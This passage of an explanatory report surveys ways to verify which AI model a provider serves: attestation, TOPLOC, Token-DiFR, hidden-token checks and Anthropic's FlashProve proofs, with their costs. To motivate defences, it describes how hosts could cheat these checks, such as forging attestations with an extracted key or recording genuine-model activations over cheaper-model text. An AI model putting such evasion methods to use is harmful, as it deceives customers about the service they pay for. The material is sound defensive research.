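A router that needs to read requests can run in its own protected environment. Tinfoil's *Simple Attestation Architecture* describes this arrangement, in which both the router and the model server present attestations before any data moves.

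Even a host that sells attested inference may not always use it. OpenRouter apparently disconnected Phala, among other hosts, after the canary test. Miller says the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Trusted hardware is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that Intel's attestations rely on from a fully updated machine. With that key, they could sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work without any protection.

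Intel says a software update can't fix the weakness in current processors. Both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to prevent. That is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but in model substitution the suspect is often the host, which may own the machine. A host with a forged attestation could report the right root hash while running a cheaper model.

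An attestation doesn't necessarily show who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at a company that uses trusted hardware, compares the big cloud providers. Google's attestations for ordinary protected virtual machines don't include a signed statement that the machine is in a Google building. Microsoft's attestations show that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the Microsoft software running beneath the customer's software matches its published source code. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign for the processors they control, but the tools for this had not been released when the review was published.

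Attestation is most convincing when the host rents its machines from a large cloud and has no physical access to them. The customer then trusts the cloud's guards and staff as well as the chip maker. If an anonymous host keeps the server at home, an attestation is probably genuine, but the host could have forged it with some effort.

Few customers use attested inference so far. Miller estimates that hosts offering it handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell it mainly as a privacy feature. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a similar service with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Cohere plans to publish the software behind Model Vault so that auditors can inspect it.

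### Traces of the computation

A host can also record some of the model's activations (intermediate numbers) and let someone with the same weights recompute them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep these records small.

For each token, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers. Every 32 tokens, the host picks the 128 largest, ignoring their signs, and notes their positions. Storing each position and value separately would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each position and stores only its 128 coefficients. With two more bytes for decoding, the record takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for all the numbers from 32 tokens.

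The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the reply one token at a time, because the model can process all the tokens in one pass. The checker then compares the 128 largest numbers from its run with the host's.

The same model's calculations won't match exactly across different chips, because computers round after every addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits. Adding 4 to 100 gives 104, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 100 + 8 rounds to 110. Such differences probably help explain why Cai and colleagues, who sent 100 queries to several hosts at a temperature of zero, never got replies that exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

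TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs them least. The computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and leading digits. The checker rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Changing the system prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

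Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. But they chose the thresholds after seeing these results, so error rates on unfamiliar hardware could be higher. They also found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect quantization, but that a checker who calibrates the test to the model can detect 4-bit weights from the same records within a few tokens.

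In tests on a model with 13 billion weights, recording took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. A host has to record every reply before it knows which ones anyone will check, so it can't prepare for an audit by recognising the questions. If each check is certain to catch a swap, then by the earlier formula for partial substitution, checking 30 randomly chosen replies is enough to catch a host that swaps the model for 10% of its replies.

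### Did the model write the text?

TOPLOC has a more basic weakness. A host could generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the finished text once through the genuine model, and record the activations from that pass. The record would pass verification even though the genuine model generated none of the text.

A host could still save money by writing text with a cheap model and then running the genuine model over it. According to *DiFR*, processing finished text is often three to five times faster than writing it. If writing a million tokens costs the host $10 with the genuine model and $0.50 with the cheap one, cheating this way would cost between $2.50 and $3.83, a saving of more than 60%. *DiFR* nevertheless argues that the host would save little, since it must still run the genuine model over every token.

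*DiFR* closes this gap with a method called Token-DiFR, which controls the randomness. When software picks a token at a temperature above zero, it typically adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest. If the host and the checker agree on the seed, the number that determines the noise, the checker can predict nearly every token. In the experiments, over 98% matched. Text from another model would match far less often.

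Token-DiFR requires nothing extra from the host, because the reply itself is the evidence. It needed about 300 tokens to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens, and with one model, differences between GPUs hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. If a host won't accept a seed, the customer can set the temperature to zero so that no random noise is involved.

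A checker might not need to tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that two runs match bit for bit if they use the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The exception was some quantization software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed, so the only extra number the host would need to record at each step is the batch size.

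Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. With exact matching, a host couldn't pass off a small change as rounding error. But the host would have to disclose its full setup, and the checker would have to reproduce it.

All these methods require the checker to have the model's weights. Customers can do the check themselves if the model is open-weight, but if it is closed, they must rely on the developer, or an auditor the developer trusts, to report the result accurately.

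### Checks hidden in encrypted requests

A customer who already uses encrypted computation can check the model with almost no extra overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a host run a model on a prompt it can't read. The customer hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the rest. The host returns the model's scores for every position, and the customer compares the scores for the hidden tokens with a stored list of correct ones.

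The scores identify the weights precisely. On the paper's measure of distance, honest runs differed by at most 10.9, while a model given one more training step differed by at least 471 and an 8-bit copy by at least 3,499.

The host can't tell which tokens are the test, but it could skip a few and hope none of those are tested. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues add one of 100 noise patterns to the prompt's tokens and train a small program to recognise the pattern from the model's output. The program is right about 99% of the time, so if its errors were independent and the customer required a match on all 128 tokens of a prompt, an honest host would fail 72% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>128</sup>). A customer could allow a few errors, but that would also let the host skip a few tokens.

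The check takes little computation only in comparison with the encryption. On Llama-2-7B, the version with noise took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100. An older zero-knowledge system took about ten hours to produce 100 tokens. The encryption splits the work between two parties, and it fails if they secretly cooperate. The customer also has to trust whoever prepared the list of correct scores and trained the program that recognises the noise.

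### Costs and remaining trust

| Evidence | Extra cost | Can the weights stay secret? | Whom the customer must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed receipt | One signature per reply | Yes | The provider, to name the model truthfully, and the register's operator |
| Trusted hardware that measures the weights | About 3% of throughput on a busy server, and slower loading | Yes, but outsiders can then confirm only that the weights haven't changed | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the people who reviewed the code |
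| TOPLOC | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token, plus one fast pass for each reply checked | Not from the checker | The checker, and the host not to have written the text with another model |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing for the host, and one fast pass for each reply checked | Not from the checker | The checker |
| Hidden tokens with noise (Pal and colleagues) | Little beyond the encryption, but about 22 seconds per token in total for a small model | No, the method assumes public weights | Whoever prepared the stored scores and the noise program, and the two computing parties not to cooperate |

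## What can FlashProve prove, and at what cost?

With FlashProve, a provider can prove that a reply is what one fixed set of weights would produce, without revealing the weights. The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, and producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model once over the same text. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds and doesn't require a GPU. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker or an outside checker. However, the provider has to cooperate, and the customer needs some reason to believe that the weights belong to the named model.

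Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it, according to Сизов (2026, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*).

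### From commitment to proof

The fullest account of the technical report comes from 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. The steps are:

1. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights.
2. A customer sends a prompt, and the provider answers as usual.
3. Afterwards, the provider runs the prompt and reply through the model again, recording every matrix multiplication, rounding step and other operation.
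4. From this record, the provider produces a proof that the operations used the committed weights, followed the agreed rules and led to the reply.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

A proof of this kind is called a zkSNARK. A correctly generated proof always passes the check (completeness), and a proof of a false claim almost never does (soundness). Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation (succinctness), and the proof reveals nothing about the secret inputs (zero knowledge). FlashProve keeps the weights and all intermediate numbers secret, but not the model's architecture. It is designed for 128-bit security, which means that forging a proof should take around 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far more than any computer could perform.

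### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking the result of a multiplication can take much less computation than producing it.

Suppose the weights are a matrix *W* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs are a matrix *X* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider says that the product *Y* = *WX* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns of *Y*:

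- first row: 2 × 19 + 3 × 22 = 104
- second row: 2 × 43 + 3 × 50 = 236

The checker then combines the columns of *X* in the same way, which gives 28 and 38, and multiplies only those two numbers by *W*:

- first row: 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 = 104
- second row: 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236

The results match, so the product passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the second row of *Y* would have given 239, and the check would have failed.

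For matrices this small, the check takes more work than multiplying them directly. But with 5,000 rows and columns, the check needs only 75 million multiplications (3 × 5,000²), while the ordinary method needs 125 billion (5,000³).

The provider must not know the random numbers before giving its answer. If it knew they would be 2 and 3, it could change 43 to 46 and 50 to 48, and the second row would still give 236. In a live conversation, the checker could wait for the answer before choosing the numbers. FlashProve's proof is a file, so the software derives the numbers from a hash of what the provider has already fixed. Changing the answer changes the hash, and so changes the numbers. Anthropic says this reliance on hashes should also protect the proofs against quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

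### Checking against weights the customer can't see

The method above requires the checker to know *W*, but the customer of a closed model has only a commitment to *W*. FlashProve handles this with a standard technique called the sumcheck protocol, which it runs about 2,000 times per request, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

Suppose a provider has four secret weights, (1, 2, 3, 4), and multiplies them by the inputs (5, 6, 7, 8). It says that the products add up to 70. To shorten the list, it blends the first half of each list with the second half, using a number *t*:

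- blended weights: (1 + 2*t*, 2 + 2*t*)
- blended inputs: (5 + 2*t*, 6 + 2*t*)

Setting *t* to 0 gives the first halves, and setting it to 1 gives the second halves. The provider multiplies the blended lists together and sends the checker the resulting polynomial:

*g*(*t*) = 17 + 28*t* + 8*t*²

The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 17 + 53 = 70, then picks a random value for *t*, say 3. The provider now has to show that the blended weights (7, 8) and blended inputs (11, 12) give *g*(3), and they do, since 7 × 11 + 8 × 12 = 173. Each round halves the lists, so a list of 4,096 weights needs only 12 rounds. In this example, another round leaves a single blended weight, and the provider proves from the commitment that this number is correct.

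If the provider had falsely claimed 71, it would have had to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most two values of *t*. The real protocol picks *t* from an enormous set, so the false claim would almost certainly lead to a wrong value for the last blended weight, which the commitment would expose.

The numbers 17, 28 and 8 depend on the weights, so a customer who collected enough such numbers could work out the weights. A zero-knowledge version prevents this by mixing in random numbers without breaking the checks. A full proof must also cover rounding and other operations that aren't multiplications, and show that each layer's output was used as the next layer's input.

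### How FlashProve saves work

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the test, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers has one shared expert that always runs and 128 others, from which a small gating component picks one for each token. Processing a token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights, and the provider needs to prove only the computation that uses them, though the commitment still covers all 400 billion.

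The proof also shows that the gating component picked the right expert. Without this, a provider could run whichever expert was most convenient and still prove that it had multiplied correctly. The customer doesn't learn which expert ran.

The provider also saves work by proving requests in batches after it has answered them. It already has the full text by then, so the model can process all the tokens in one pass. The requests in a batch share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. Proving one request alone takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. Razzaq reports that increasing the batch from 24 to 64 raises the speed only from 111 to 123 tokens per second, and that the larger batch is unreliable on 80-gigabyte GPUs.

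If the proof is generated afterwards, the customer gets the reply at normal speed and the proof some minutes later. The proof comes too late if an attacker has tampered with the reply to make an agent run a harmful command. The delay matters much less in a dispute about whether a seller swapped the model, because the customer can wait for a refund.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic ran the test on 24 processor cores and one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The test used public 4-bit weights. These take up about 232 gigabytes in FlashProve, so the software kept them in the server's main memory and loaded them into the GPU a piece at a time. The table combines figures from 孙 and Pogorelec.

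| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Customer's one-time download | About 6.5 MB |
| Producing proofs, in batches of 24 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for one 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof, 24 processor threads | About 17 seconds |
| Checking a proof, one thread | About 21 seconds |
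| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

The cost of committing is negligible. At 24 requests every 223 seconds, one GPU would need almost five years to prove 16 million requests.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as in the earlier example about hosts, proving costs about $5 in GPU rent per million tokens, compared with about 7 cents for processing the same text normally. Many customers wouldn't pay that much extra for every reply.

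As the baseline, Anthropic used vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s, and adjusted for the number of GPUs. 孙 says the comparison covers only prefill, in which the model processes existing text in one pass. Writing a reply takes longer per token, often three to five times as long according to *DiFR*. If about a third of a request's tokens belong to the reply, proving would take very roughly 30 to 40 times the GPU time of the whole request. Proving therefore takes a lot of GPU time, but probably not as much as the headline figures suggest.

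Checking a proof is easy in an occasional dispute but inconvenient for every request. A customer who makes 1,000 requests a day would have to download almost 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly five hours checking them one at a time. Extra threads barely speed up a single check, so checking 24 proofs at once with one thread each would be much faster, if the computer has enough memory.

### How much of the reply does a proof cover?

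In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt. The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens in the request, most of which were only context. Such a proof would be little use to a customer, because the provider could generate the first token with the promised model and the rest with a cheaper one.

Anthropic also tested proofs that checked every token of the reply, which is the version a customer would need. These took no measurably longer to produce. The speed was about 39 reply tokens per second, which implies an average reply of about 360 tokens.

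Each proof shows that a token in the reply had the highest score of all possible next tokens, which is the token a server picks at temperature zero. If every token passes, the reply is exactly what the committed model would have written, so it doesn't matter whether a cheaper model drafted it first, as it does with TOPLOC.

Many services use higher temperatures, however. A proof covering their replies would also have to include the random numbers that the server used. The provider would have to fix these numbers in advance, for example by agreeing on a seed with the customer, as in Token-DiFR. Otherwise it could choose numbers that made another model's text look genuine.

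FlashProve also requires converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and round differently. An honest provider that answered with its usual software and proved the reply with the integer version could therefore fail the check. Even if the two versions picked the same token 98% of the time, they would agree on all of a 300-token reply only about 0.2% of the time (0.98<sup>300</sup>). The provider would have to serve the integer version to customers, or customers would have to accept some mismatches, which a dishonest provider could exploit.

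The 1,024-token limit is the most serious one for everyday use. The prompt and reply together can be only about 750 English words, which is enough for a short question but not for a long document or most coding-agent work. The hidden prompts that some resellers seem to add would exceed the limit on their own.

### Other proof systems

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, also produced a proof for Maverick. 孙 reports that generating the proof took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

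By these figures, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf, and 杨 reports a similar improvement. But FlashProve ran on a much more powerful machine and proved 24 requests together. When it proved one request at a time, it was only about 900 times as fast, and the better hardware accounts for part of that. Proof size is a better comparison because faster hardware doesn't make a proof smaller. FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, though the two tests didn't prove exactly the same thing.

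Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* is another open-source system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Its developers call it the first to cover a language model's whole computation. They published results for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on a server without a GPU. Both models are far smaller than Maverick. The published proving times don't show whether DeepProve would be faster than FlashProve on the same model and machine.

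The startup Attestable announced $20 million of funding in August 2026 and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs for AI. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, about 16 times FlashProve's limit, and relies on integer arithmetic for matrix multiplication. The company calls both restrictions temporary. It ran its benchmarks on one H100 and describes them as alpha results.

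Attestable and Anthropic used the same type of GPU, but that isn't enough to rank their speeds. A proof for a mixture-of-experts model covers only the active weights, and a speed in tokens per second may count the prompt, the reply or both. noze also cites a preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core, but doesn't describe the experiment. Dividing that figure by FlashProve's would give a large ratio that means very little.

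### What have computers checked?

Claude wrote much of FlashProve's code and documentation, and people can't easily audit that much cryptography by hand. Anthropic therefore had the main security claims checked in Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. According to 杨, the Lean files take up nearly 400 megabytes, or 95% of the published repository. Human reviewers can concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements, because Lean checks the steps in between.

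The theorems cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. As Pogorelec explains, Anthropic also wrote a program in Lean that checks FlashProve's proofs, and showed that it accepts only what the soundness theorem allows. That program is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two programs agreed on every proof in the tests.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the running code all match. If a line in the C++ program skipped one comparison when two tokens had the same score, the theorem would still be true of the protocol in Lean, but an attacker might get a false proof past the C++ program. Agreement on test proofs makes a large mismatch unlikely, but an attacker would look for an unusual, untested case. In an important dispute, the customer could run the slower Lean program as well.

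A person also has to confirm that the theorem describes what the customer cares about, because Lean would accept a correct proof about the wrong model architecture. Anthropic has published an interactive tool to help people read the theorem statements.

The software that produces proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound checking program accept a false claim, because soundness has to hold whatever software the provider runs. But a bug could make an honest provider's proof fail or leak information about the weights, so most of this risk falls on the provider. A lab whose weights are worth billions of dollars may reasonably want more assurance before it publishes millions of proofs.

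Checking in Lean also doesn't replace review by other cryptographers. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes using Claude and Lean to check the main theorems of VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to other proof systems. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems followed from their assumptions but did not consider this a substitute for thorough peer review.

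### Proving a random sample

A provider could need far less computation by proving only some of its replies. Suppose a customer saves every prompt and reply, then at the end of the month picks one request in a thousand at random and asks for proofs. The provider couldn't know which requests the customer would pick when it answered them, and it can't change the replies afterward because the customer already has them.

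Proving 0.1% of requests adds about 7% to the provider's GPU time if proving a request takes 72 times its ordinary GPU time, and about 9% if it takes 94 times.

If the provider swapped the model on 10% of requests, the chance that any given request is both swapped and picked is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. By the earlier formula for partial substitution, a 95% chance of picking at least one swapped reply takes

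*m* = ln(20) / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000 requests

Only about 30 of these need proofs. One H100 could produce them in less than ten minutes, and the customer could check them in about the same time. If the provider swapped the model on only 1% of requests, the customer would need about 300 proofs, which would take about 300,000 requests at the same sampling rate.

The chance of catching a substitution depends more on the number of proofs than on the number of requests. A customer who sends 3,000 requests a month could ask for proofs of 30 of them (1%) and have the same 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model on 10% of requests. The proofs would add about 72% to that customer's GPU time, but the absolute amount would still be small.

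A missing proof for a sampled reply must count as a failure, because a provider that had substituted another model could say it had lost the records. The customer also needs the provider's signature on every prompt and reply, so that the provider can't deny having sent a reply. The customer must choose the sample, or the two sides must agree on a source of randomness that neither controls, because a provider that can choose will prove only the replies that came from the promised model.

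With these rules, the seller has no test questions to recognise. One failed proof shows that something is wrong, as long as the provider serves the same integer version of the model that it proves. A text-based test needs many suspicious replies to rule out chance.

### Who has to cooperate?

The provider has to keep or recover the full text of each request, run extra hardware and answer demands for proofs. A reseller that swaps models has no reason to do any of this. But a missing proof is weak evidence of dishonesty as long as honest sellers don't supply proofs either. If large providers offered proofs, customers could treat a refusal as a warning.

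A reseller that buys from the model's developer can't produce proofs itself, because it doesn't have the weights. The developer would have to produce them and the reseller would have to pass them on, but any proof the reseller altered would fail verification. Customers could also detect a reseller that had secretly added text to their prompts, because the proof would match the altered prompt, not the customer's.

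The customer's software needs the whole input to check a proof, which creates a difficulty even for honest companies, because many apps keep their system prompts secret. An app's owner could check the proofs, but users would then have to trust the owner. Models that reason before answering raise the same problem, since the final answer depends on reasoning that developers often keep private. A developer would have to reveal the reasoning or find a way to keep it secret inside the proof.

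Someone also has to confirm that the commitment was made from the named model, because a host could commit to a small model, call it Maverick and still produce valid proofs. For an open-weight model, the developer or an independent auditor could make the commitment from the released weights and publish it. They would also have to decide which version counts as the named model. Anthropic's test used 4-bit weights from a third party, converted to integers, so the proofs apply to that version and not to the 16-bit model that Meta trained.

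With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer that the weights belong to the model it names. Like Tinfoil's root hash, the commitment can only show that the weights haven't changed since the developer published it. A customer who checked the proof for an affected reply would detect a silent switch to another model, such as OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests, but the proof wouldn't reveal a reduced reasoning budget.

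Independent evaluators could rely on a commitment without trusting the model's name. An evaluator would test a model, check proofs of its answers, and publish the results next to the commitment. A customer who later received a proof against the same commitment would know the tested weights had produced the reply. This would prevent a developer from giving evaluators one model and customers another. Сизов mentions a related trick: a company secretly using a more expensive model to inflate its benchmark scores.

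A provider could also prove to a third party which model had done a piece of work. In an example from Anthropic that 孙 describes, a provider proves that a particular model used at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in a software patch and found none. One H100, proving 39 reply tokens per second, would take about seven hours to produce those proofs. At present, though, the model would have to search in fragments of at most 1,024 tokens, which would work poorly for most kinds of flaw.
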